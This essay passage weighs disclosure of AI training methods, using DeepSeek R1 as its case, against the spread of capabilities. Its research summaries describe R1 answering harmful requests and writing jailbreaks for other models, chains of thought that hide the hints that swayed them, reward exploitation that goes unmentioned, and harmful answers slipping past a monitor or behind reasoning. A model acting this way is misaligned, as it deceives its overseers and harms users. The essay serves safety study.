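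Some of these declines are less alarming than they look. Accuracy on short moral questions fell from 59.1% to 25.7% after fine-tuning, but the refusal rate on the same harmless questions rose from 0.5% to 82.7%, so the models had mostly stopped answering. The models were also weak. In the group Kini and colleagues used to illustrate the gain in reasoning, accuracy on the AIME rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, whereas R1 scored 79.8%.

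In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested R1 itself on 200 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench set, using another model to judge the responses. R1 responded harmfully to 30.0% of them and DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, to 18.0%. The gap was widest for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where the rates were 46.4% for R1 and 3.6% for V3. Those percentages fit a small sample of 28 requests, of which R1 would have answered 13 harmfully and V3 one.

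Marjanović and colleagues also asked R1 to write jailbreaks, and these worked on other companies' models. The jailbreaks raised the proportion of harmful responses from 0.5% to 73.0% for Google's Gemma-2-9B and from 13.5% to 76.0% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

They did not find R1's weakness surprising, because DeepSeek had not given it extensive safety training. This makes the comparison with V3 poor evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, since more safety training might have closed the gap. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *When Thinking Backfires*, where they found that misalignment can emerge when reasoning gets stronger and looked for the cause inside the models. Certain attention heads, components that control which earlier text a model draws on, help it refuse by attending less to its own chain of thought. They also found that after fine-tuning on certain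 patterns of reasoning, reasoning and safety became more entangled in the neurons that matter for safety than in others. If so, a developer who strengthens a model's reasoning can't assume that its refusals will stay the same.

### Does R1 admit what influenced it?

OpenAI's plan to search o1's chain of thought for warning signs works only if that text accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Outsiders couldn't check whether it did because OpenAI hid the text, but they could run this check on DeepSeek's R1, whose chain of thought was visible.

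Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue changed a model's answer, they used another model to check whether the chain of thought described the cue as an influence, rather than just repeating it. For the professor cue, it did so in 59% of cases for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and 7% for its non-reasoning model V3. The rates were 47% and 68% for reasoning models from Alibaba and Google, and no higher than 13% for any non-reasoning model.

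R1 did worse with other cues. When it followed a black square printed beside the suggested answer, it mentioned the square's influence 25% of the time. When the user merely objected and asked "Are you sure?", the models mentioned this influence very rarely or never.

DeepSeek's account of the training suggested an explanation. R1's reinforcement learning had mostly rewarded correct answers, whatever the chain of thought contained, while developers of ordinary chat models usually reward the whole response according to how much people would like it. Chua and Evans suspected that the second kind of reward teaches models to leave out awkward influences. To test this, they had GPT-4o act as a reward model and score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one admitted the cue's influence. GPT-4o preferred the response without the admission 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which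 model had written the pair. Chua and Evans called this indirect evidence because they couldn't examine the reward models that companies use.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on their company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how the researchers inserted six kinds of hints into questions from two standard benchmarks. The hints included the user's opinion and information that the model should not have had. When a hint changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. In a further experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Anthropic could compare Claude with a rival's model only because DeepSeek let people read R1's reasoning.

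Young then used the same six kinds of hints on 12 open-weight models, in 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for a ByteDance model to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Anthropic's researchers had found. Differences in scoring probably account for part of the gap, since three scoring methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases. The kind of hint matters too. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. No single percentage can therefore describe how honest R1's reasoning is. But because R1 is open, anyone who doubts one of these figures can rerun the test.

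Young's keyword search also found the acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A researcher who sees only the answers would therefore miss most of them.

### Looking inside open reasoning models

Other researchers needed the weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied three of R1's distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They wanted to control habits that distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones, such as backtracking, which means abandoning one approach to try another. They proceeded as follows:

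1. The models wrote chains of thought for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed each habit.
2. For each layer of the network, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, over the passages that showed a habit. They then subtracted the average over all the text. For backtracking, the steering vector is u = (mean activation in backtracking passages) − (mean activation overall).
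3. They estimated in which layer the vector had most effect on what the model wrote next.
4. They added the vector to the activations in that layer, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 50 new tasks.

Adding the vector made the models backtrack more and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The same procedure worked for expressing uncertainty and for testing ideas on examples. Researchers had developed this technique on ordinary language models, so some of what they knew still applied to reasoning models. However, DeepSeek had trained the distilled models by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The vectors may therefore reflect how a small model copies R1's style more than what reinforcement learning did to R1.

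Researchers have also used open reasoning models to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues had discovered it when a model they fine-tuned to write insecure code began to assert, among other things, that AI should enslave humanity.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the small reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from 0% to 100%. He tested whether the model sought resources for itself, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even with 75% harmful advice, and the damage became visible only at 90%.

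Kaplan then switched the reasoning off. With the same weights, the model now behaved steadily worse as the proportion of harmful advice grew, and measurements of its activations had been shifting in the same direction all along. A company that tested the model only in its default setting would have passed it, and a customer who turned off the reasoning to save money would have seen the bad behavior. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless text hid some of the change, roughly half as much as real reasoning did, though Kaplan was less sure of that estimate.

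A larger model gave a different result. Kaplan reports that Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice with reasoning off and tested it with reasoning on. Harmful answers still appeared, often after a harmless-sounding justification that got past a monitor. The effects were much weaker in a model with 8 billion parameters. Reasoning may therefore hide this kind of damage only in small models, but the experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

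### What the researchers needed

| Study | Visible chain of thought | Weights | Account of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Needed | Not needed for the main test | Needed to choose a fair comparison and explain the result |
| Anthropic's hint test | Needed | Not needed for R1 | Not needed |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Needed to study the reasoning, but not to count harmful answers | Not needed for the safety tests | Helped with interpretation |
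| Venhoff and colleagues | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Kaplan | Not needed for the main result | Needed to fine-tune the model and read its activations | Not needed |
| Kini and colleagues | Not needed, since they judged only final answers | Needed to measure how far a model had drifted from the original | Needed to sort the models by route |

None of these researchers needed a recipe detailed enough to repeat. Most of their work would have been possible even if DeepSeek had released R1 and said almost nothing about how it was made. This weakens the case for publishing recipes, but not the case for giving outsiders systems to study. Marjanović and colleagues complained that OpenAI had kept the wider research community from studying reasoning more deeply by withholding o1's chains of thought as well as its recipe.

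An outline of the training was still useful because it told researchers what to compare. DeepSeek had disclosed that R1 and V3 started from the same base model, so Chua and Evans could attribute the difference between 59% and 7% to what came after pretraining. They could only suspect that Google's pair of models shared a base, a question Google could have settled in a few sentences.

### Open models as stand-ins

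Outsiders usually study small or open models, hoping to learn about the most advanced closed ones. They have little choice because training a leading system is so expensive. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that computer science in universities is not structured to support work on that scale.

Findings don't always carry over, even from one open model to another. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that misbehave mainly when a prompt from their training reappears. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses written with a chain of thought reduced this misbehaviour from 18.4% to 3.1%. The same remedy made almost no difference on Qwen3-32B, which still misbehaved 17.0% of the time.

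Size may not be the main problem. Young found that training method and model family predict a model's faithfulness better than parameter count does. Among newer models, Marjanović and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, but gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned very differently. R1 may therefore be a poor guide to OpenAI's closed models.

This gives outsiders a better reason to want to know the method than any in the table. If the training method matters more than size, a small model can be a good stand-in for a large one as long as its developer trained it similarly. Outsiders can only choose or build such a model if they know how the large one was trained. In 2025, anyone who used R1 to learn about o1 had to guess how similar their training was, because OpenAI had described its method in only a few sentences.

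### Safety research that companies don't publish

Insiders have the best models and the most computing power, so they may find the same faults first, but they don't always report them. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects accounts from current and former employees of the three leading companies. Its author was confident that the companies keep some safety research to themselves, but much less confident about why.

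Accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he acknowledged his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to such risks.

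The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind made "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months before publication. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy. One said that the company publishes safety research even when this hurts it commercially, though it doesn't publish all of it. The other said that researchers are generally free to publish but have to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

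Lack of time probably explains much of the unpublished work. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a jailbreak that works on a released model. The post also lists selfish motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe one. It might keep quiet about a remedy it finds too expensive, to avoid criticism for not using it, or about a problem it can't solve.

Review before publication can also prevent research from starting. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account, but it fits Adler's. Outsiders do not face this pressure. Even if insiders have already found a fault and kept quiet, an outsider who finds it again informs the company's competitors, customers and governments.

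Transformer also warns that many safety researchers at non-profit organisations share the same few funders, live in the same few cities and know one another socially, so they may mistake groupthink for truth. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's estimate, because ten times as many people from that circle would not bring ten times as much independent judgement. R1 did, however, draw in researchers from elsewhere. Most of the *Thoughtology* team worked at universities in Montreal, Yan and colleagues at universities in London and Saudi Arabia, and Young at a business school in Las Vegas.

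### Whether developers respond

There is little evidence that any developer changed how it trains or tests its models because of this work. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, five months after Marjanović and colleagues reported the model's weaknesses. But DeepSeek's paper had gone through peer review in the meantime, and the order of events doesn't show what prompted the evaluation. Similarly, the newer DeepSeek model that ranked first in Young's test may be more candid than R1 for reasons unrelated to criticism.

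Developers' own reports suggest they have been slow to broaden their tests. Kini and colleagues checked which of their six areas appear in the reports on eight models or model families, including o1, R1's distilled models and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026. By their count, five of the eight covered safety and three covered bias. None covered toxicity, privacy, moral judgement or questions about recent events.

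Only other researchers have clearly built on the published work. Young reused the hints from Anthropic's test. Kaplan reused one team's collection of harmful medical advice and another team's program for reading activations. Developers may also have used some of the published work, but a company that keeps its training method secret also hides whether it has used outside findings.

Developers' choices about what to adopt are likely to depend on how much work a change takes and whether it makes their product less attractive. Kaplan's advice to test a model with reasoning both on and off requires only a second round of tests. If Chua and Evans are right about rewards, a developer that wants candid chains of thought would have to stop rewarding them for pleasing people, which could make its product less attractive. DeepSeek did the opposite in the last stage of R1's training, when its safety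 reward covered the chain of thought.

### Whether the findings come in time

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. AI researchers avoid most of this delay by posting papers online before peer review. Marjanović and colleagues posted theirs in April 2025, less than three months after DeepSeek released R1, and Venhoff and colleagues followed in June. Deeper work can take much longer. In October 2026, 21 months after R1 came out, Kaplan showed how reasoning can hide a change in a model's behaviour.

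These findings all came too late to affect the release of R1. DeepSeek had published the weights on the first day and couldn't take them back, so outsiders could only warn users and influence later models. Kokotajlo's proposal avoids this problem because his 10,000 researchers would examine models that a company was still using internally. The equivalent for a training method would be to tell researchers about it before the developer uses it on a large scale.

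If OpenAI had published its training method when it announced o1, outside researchers could have started studying the method up to four months before R1 appeared. But they would also have needed access to a model trained that way or the means to train one.

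## The argument that disclosure spreads capabilities to other developers

If OpenAI had published o1's training method in September 2024, every other developer would have had the same four-month start as the safety researchers. The argument against disclosure has four premises:

1. A published recipe cuts the time and money that others need to build a comparable system.
2. The main beneficiaries are developers who could apply the method but would not soon have found it, those in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".
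3. Some of them are less careful than the developer that made the discovery.
4. Publication shortens the discoverer's lead, which a careful developer could have spent on safety.

Disclosing a training method can shrink the discoverer's lead over other developers. That could make AI development less safe even if those developers are as careful as the discoverer, because developers in a close race have little time for safety work.

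### Bostrom on openness and racing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the long-term effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when leading AI companies still published much of their research. He reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the frontier and the last stage of the race to build superintelligent AI will be more closely contested.

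In a close race, the leader can't pause without risking its lead. Bostrom imagined that making a system safe takes six months of work after the rest of it is finished, perhaps because nobody can design the safeguards until the system exists. A leader that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is only two months ahead loses its place to a developer that skips it. Safeguards that reduce performance cause the same problem. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind.

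Bostrom also expected a larger pool of competitors to contain at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each of n competitors independently has a probability q of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 10%, a figure made up for illustration, the probability is 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten. Publishing a method adds to n. It may also raise q, since competitors who feel that rivals are close behind are more tempted to skip safeguards.

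Bostrom doubted that having many AI systems would be safer. Some people hope that the others could restrain any one that went wrong, but openness makes it easier for developers to use the same code and algorithms, so their systems may all have the same flaw.

Bostrom also considered the case for openness. People deceive themselves more easily about the safety of what they are building than about its abilities, which they can measure, so safety work may gain more from outside criticism than capability research does. But safety work tends to be open anyway, so more openness may mostly speed up other work. Bostrom did not claim to know which consideration outweighs the other. He favoured openness about safety techniques and wanted outsiders to help with safety research where this was possible without revealing too much else.

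The argument about racing works only if the leader is careful and would use its lead for safety. Kokotajlo came to doubt this when he turned against secrecy. If he is right, publication does little to reduce safety work, because the leader wouldn't have done much more of it even with a longer lead.

Events in the weeks after R1's release are only weak evidence about racing. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, report that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days and released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January in response. They also mention speculation that OpenAI rushed out its next product, but say it was too early to tell. Even if OpenAI did rush, the cause was probably competition from a strong, cheap product, which DeepSeek could have offered without publishing how it trained R1.

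### Aschenbrenner on the secrets of the next paradigm

Bostrom thought openness would do less harm early on. If advanced AI is still far away, whatever a company publishes today will have spread by the time the race reaches its last stage. A developer could therefore start out open and become secretive later.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that AI companies should now keep their methods secret. He wrote that they were already developing the key techniques for AGI. He expected training ever larger models on internet text to run out of data, and named reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a system learns by competing against itself) and synthetic data as candidates for the "next paradigm". He argued that a competitor without these techniques would be stuck, however many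 chips it had.

Aschenbrenner considered these secrets more urgent to protect than model weights. GPT-4 weights stolen in 2024 would soon be out of date, but a thief who learned the new techniques could use them in every later model. He estimated that American companies' secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He warned that without much better security, the key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

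He also argued that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would give it none.

Three months later OpenAI announced o1, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and four months after that DeepSeek published R1. Aschenbrenner had named the right kind of method. His expectation that secrecy could keep American companies years ahead looks weaker, unless DeepSeek obtained OpenAI's method through a leak. He also worried almost entirely about American secrets reaching China, but a Chinese company published the first detailed description of how to train a model like o1.

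The factor of 10 to 100 is the combined effect of several years of secrets. Aschenbrenner estimated that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, with further gains from techniques that make better use of a trained model. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years of discoveries and a hundredfold advantage takes four. One published recipe would usually give a much smaller advantage. Aschenbrenner also had a personal interest in the subject, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he is an AI investor.

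### Access and performance

Cheaper training helps large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so leading developers can also train more capable models than before.

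In their model, a developer invests i dollars in computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations b the money buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms determines the performance p that those operations produce:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

A better training method lets every developer who knows it get higher performance from the same investment, or the same performance from a smaller investment.

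Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for any level of performance to a quarter. Some dangerous ability appears at a level that costs $100 million with the old method, and therefore $25 million with the new one. With three invented developers, the method has these effects:

| Developer | Budget | What the budget is worth with the new method | Can it reach the $100 million level? |
|---|---|---|---|
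| Leader | $400 million | $1,600 million | Yes, with either method |
| Second-rank company | $40 million | $160 million | Only with the new method |
| Small group | $4 million | $16 million | No |

If the leader keeps the method secret, its effective budget is 40 times that of the second-rank company ($1,600 million against $40 million). If it publishes, the ratio falls to ten, where it was before the discovery. The leader reaches its new level of performance either way, so publication mainly changes when the second-rank company crosses the threshold.

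The length of the delay depends on how fast that company would have improved without the method. It needs 2.5 times as much effective computing to get from $40 million to $100 million. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that better algorithms have multiplied effective computing about threefold a year, and that frontier developers have increased their training computing about fivefold a year. A company with a fixed budget that benefits from all the other algorithmic improvements would need ln 2.5 / ln 3 years, or about ten months. If it also increased its computing fivefold a year, its effective computing would grow 15-fold a year, and the delay would be ln 2.5 / ln 15 years, or about four months.

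By the same arithmetic, the secret adds about six months to the leader's lead, because a rival whose effective computing grows 15-fold a year makes up a fourfold disadvantage in ln 4 / ln 15 years. Bostrom imagined that a careful developer might need about six months for its safety work. Whether the extra time matters depends on how large the leader's other advantages are and how it uses the time.

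The example assumes the same fourfold saving for every ability, but the benefits of reasoning training vary. It greatly improved DeepSeek's results in mathematics without any further pretraining, but did little for factual recall. Nobody knows how much pretraining would have been needed to produce the same improvement in mathematics. A new method may therefore be worth far more than a fourfold saving for some abilities and almost nothing for others.

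Pilz and colleagues explained why their initial assumption, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, is unrealistic. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that new algorithms now spread mainly when employees change companies, and otherwise through leaks or parallel discovery. Publishing a method lets everyone benefit from it equally.

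They also expected leaders to be the first to discover most dangerous abilities, because these usually require high performance. Governments and companies can use the time before others catch up to test for the danger and prepare defences. In the example, publication would shorten that time by four to ten months.

Even total secrecy would only delay the spread of an ability, since other improvements continue. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. He calculates that training a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 would cost around $83 in 2029 on this trend, though he warns that progress could plateau. A thousandfold fall in five years is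 about fourfold a year, so keeping the method in the example secret would delay a small group with a fixed budget by about a year.

### What followed R1

Researchers reported versions of DeepSeek's method within days. On 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. Mercer and colleagues recount that the group applied reinforcement learning directly to this model, without worked examples or a reward model, using only 8,000 problems from MATH, a standard collection. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% on the AIME and from 52.4% to 77.2% on the MATH test. Its chains of thought grew longer and it began to check its own work, as R1-Zero had done. An earlier system had achieved comparable results with more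 than 50 times as much data and a more complicated procedure.

The Hong Kong group used PPO, the older algorithm, instead of DeepSeek's GRPO. The two projects shared the simple idea of starting from a base model and rewarding correct answers. Five days is also very little time to plan, run and write up such an experiment, so the group had probably begun before it could read DeepSeek's paper.

TinyZero, a project by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the idea for even less money. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations, check them and try again, and the team said that anyone could repeat the experiment for less than $30. This showed impressively how simple the method is, but it produced a small model that was good at one kind of puzzle.

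Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had withheld. *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025) reports that by early February the project had released a training script for GRPO. Lewis Tunstall told Meyer that people had already used it successfully on a range of models, some small enough to run in a web browser. The team was still preparing datasets, mostly of mathematical problems, and Tunstall said the next big question was how easily the method would scale up to DeepSeek's V3.

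The s1 project, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, is often mentioned along with these replications, but it used distillation without any reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with chains of thought written by a Google model, not by R1. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $21 at $3 per chip-hour. The resulting model scored 56.7% on the AIME when the researchers made it think for longer.

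In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, an open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematical problems. With unmodified GRPO, the model scored 30% on the AIME, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for a model of the same size. After the researchers made several changes to the algorithm, the model reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. They also published their code and data.

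| Project | Starting model | Training data | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong group | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 8,000 mathematical problems | Not stated | AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Number puzzles | Under $30 | Learned to search and check in one game |
| Open-R1, by February 2025 | Various | Mathematical datasets in preparation | Not stated | Working script for GRPO |
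| s1 | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32 billion | 1,000 questions with a Google model's reasoning | About 7 chip-hours | 56.7% on the AIME |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 17,000 mathematical problems | Not stated | 50% on the AIME |

These projects strongly support the premise that a recipe saves others time and money. DeepSeek's January paper was enough for small demonstrations, but a well-staffed team that wanted to match DeepSeek's results at 32 billion parameters still had to work out details that the paper omitted. That team then published the details, so the next team didn't have to rediscover them. A developer that discloses only part of a method can therefore expect others to fill in the rest, which took about two months in this case.

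None of the costs include the base model. All four projects with a named starting model used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which may have made the method look easier than it is. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the Hong Kong researchers and their collaborators found that Qwen2.5 base models could already follow instructions and reflect on their own answers before any reinforcement learning. They tried the method on ten base models, including Llama and Mistral models. It could also succeed outside the Qwen family, but models behaved differently during training, and the team had to monitor it carefully.

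By October 2025, researchers had also extended the method beyond mathematics and programming. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) lists several such projects, including RLMT, which applied the method to open-ended requests whose answers no program can check. DeepSeek's paper thus gave other developers a starting point for research that DeepSeek had not done itself.

### Recipe, weights and distillation

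DeepSeek published R1's recipe and weights on the same day, so the effects of one can be mistaken for effects of the other. The Hong Kong experiment, TinyZero and DAPO would all have been possible if DeepSeek had published only the recipe. Anyone could have run R1 or trained a smaller model on its outputs without the recipe. The s1 project needed neither the recipe nor the weights. Open-R1 drew on both, since it planned to collect reasoning examples from R1 and to rebuild the reinforcement learning.

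AIME scores for models built on Qwen2.5-32B or its close relatives give a rough idea of what each route was worth to a developer with a modest base model:

| Route | Model | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own method, before R1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 |
| Reinforcement learning by DeepSeek | DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison | 47.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an improved recipe | DAPO | 50 |
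| Distillation from a Google model, 1,000 examples | s1 | 56.7 |
| Distillation from R1, about 800,000 examples | R1's distilled 32-billion-parameter model | 72.6 |

The recipe brought other teams to about the level Alibaba had reached two months before R1 appeared. Distillation gave them much better results, as it had in DeepSeek's own comparison, and it required very little data for s1.

The recipe is more useful to a developer with a base model as good as V3, and it stays useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who obtains a model's weights can use them immediately, while someone who learns a training method can apply it to successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots helpful. A rival that had learned of it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could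 have improved every language model it trained afterward. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for another developer to advance first.

Disclosing the training recipe therefore matters more for the argument's premises about racing between developers, while releasing the weights matters more to anyone who wants a capable model now and can't afford to train one.

### How far open models trail behind

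If disclosure spreads capabilities, the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones should shrink, and it seems to have done so. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. In May 2026 Epoch put the lag at about four months.

R1's publication can't fully explain the narrower gap. R1 came out four months and eight days after o1-preview, so the lag for reasoning models was already about four months when DeepSeek disclosed its methods. At most, the paper could have helped others keep the gap from widening again.

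Other developers had found similar methods by then. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Mercer and colleagues report that it scored 77.5% on the AIME and was also trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation, larger computing budgets and improvements in pretraining also helped open models, and nobody has separated their effects from the recipe's.

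The lag also depends on companies' decisions to release weights. If one strong developer stops releasing them, the measured gap grows even though developers know as much as before. A disappointing release also widens the gap. Özcan and colleagues report that in early 2025 DeepSeek caught up with the closed models, but Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic then moved ahead again with new closed models, and an update to R1 brought DeepSeek close to them again.

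Finally, a comparison of released models leaves out whatever companies are still using internally. Kokotajlo guesses that the public learns of a capability three to nine months after it first exists. If that is about right, the leaders' real advantage in May 2026 was larger than four months.

### Are chips, data and base models the real constraint?

The main objection to the diffusion argument is that a training recipe is useless without the chips, data and staff to carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues largely accept this, but add that a thief without these resources could still sell the recipe to a better-equipped developer.

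DeepSeek had far more resources than the published costs of its final training runs suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite outside analysts who estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that a small group with a good idea can match the leading developers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, developed the objection in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He considered V3 the more important technical achievement and thought that R1 mostly reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1. In his view, several companies could make good reasoning models then because large-scale reinforcement learning was new, and developers were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this to end soon, once the leaders were spending hundreds of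 millions or billions of dollars, and concluded that access to chips would decide which companies stayed at the frontier.

Amodei also estimated that overall training efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and argued that companies spend the savings on more capable models instead of cutting their budgets. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Amodei had an interest in the outcome, since DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

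The replications support his view that the base model is important. Mercer and colleagues report that researchers had tried similar methods two years earlier with much worse results, apparently because the base models weren't good enough. DeepSeek's own attempts with small general-purpose models had also failed.

However, developers can now get a base model without training one. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek released those of V3-Base. Anyone who downloads V3-Base can skip the pretraining and pay only for the reasoning training, which takes a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chip time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think post-training techniques may deserve particular attention. These techniques are relatively cheap, so a small team can use them to improve a published model that it could not have trained itself. The objection therefore applies most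 to pretraining recipes and least to recipes like R1's, at least while companies keep releasing strong base models.

Amodei's explanation has held up better than his prediction that the period in which many companies could keep up would end quickly as the leaders spent more. Sixteen months later, Epoch estimated the lag at about four months, no longer than the one between o1-preview and R1. Chips may still be the constraint, because the companies behind the best open models may also have increased their spending. If they did, published recipes have mainly helped well-funded developers, and the small groups that rebuilt R1-Zero's method for a few dollars have stayed far from the frontier.

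## Careless developers, hostile developers and the defences against each

A careless developer that picks up a published training method wants a product that works, but spends too little on making it safe. If the paper also describes a cheap safety fix, the developer may well use it. A hostile developer wants the harmful ability itself and will leave the fix out, so protection must come from outside the model, for example from patched software, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or police work. Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether defences are available can therefore have opposite answers for the same method, depending on which kind of developer one fears.

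### Cases that fit neither type well

Some firms know what safety work they should do but skip it to keep up with rivals, so publishing another fix does little to change their behaviour unless the fix takes almost no time or money. They may respond to rules, though. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that within weeks, while the ban was still a draft, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive abilities and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons.

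People who strip the safeguards from an open-weight model are harder to classify as careless or hostile. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Some of the people who do this are hostile, while others are probably tired of refusals. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, often without standard tests detecting the change. A published warning would help only those who do it by accident. Once any user, even a careless one, uploads the altered model, hostile users can download it instead of removing the safeguards themselves.

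A hostile state programme may still be careful to keep its AI under control. A military that builds AI to attack foreign networks wants it to obey orders, so it would adopt published research on controlling AI systems. This would make an accident less likely and the weapon more reliable. Such a programme is also likely to have the staff to discover a new training method, or the spies to steal it, so publication would probably save it less time than a second-rank company.

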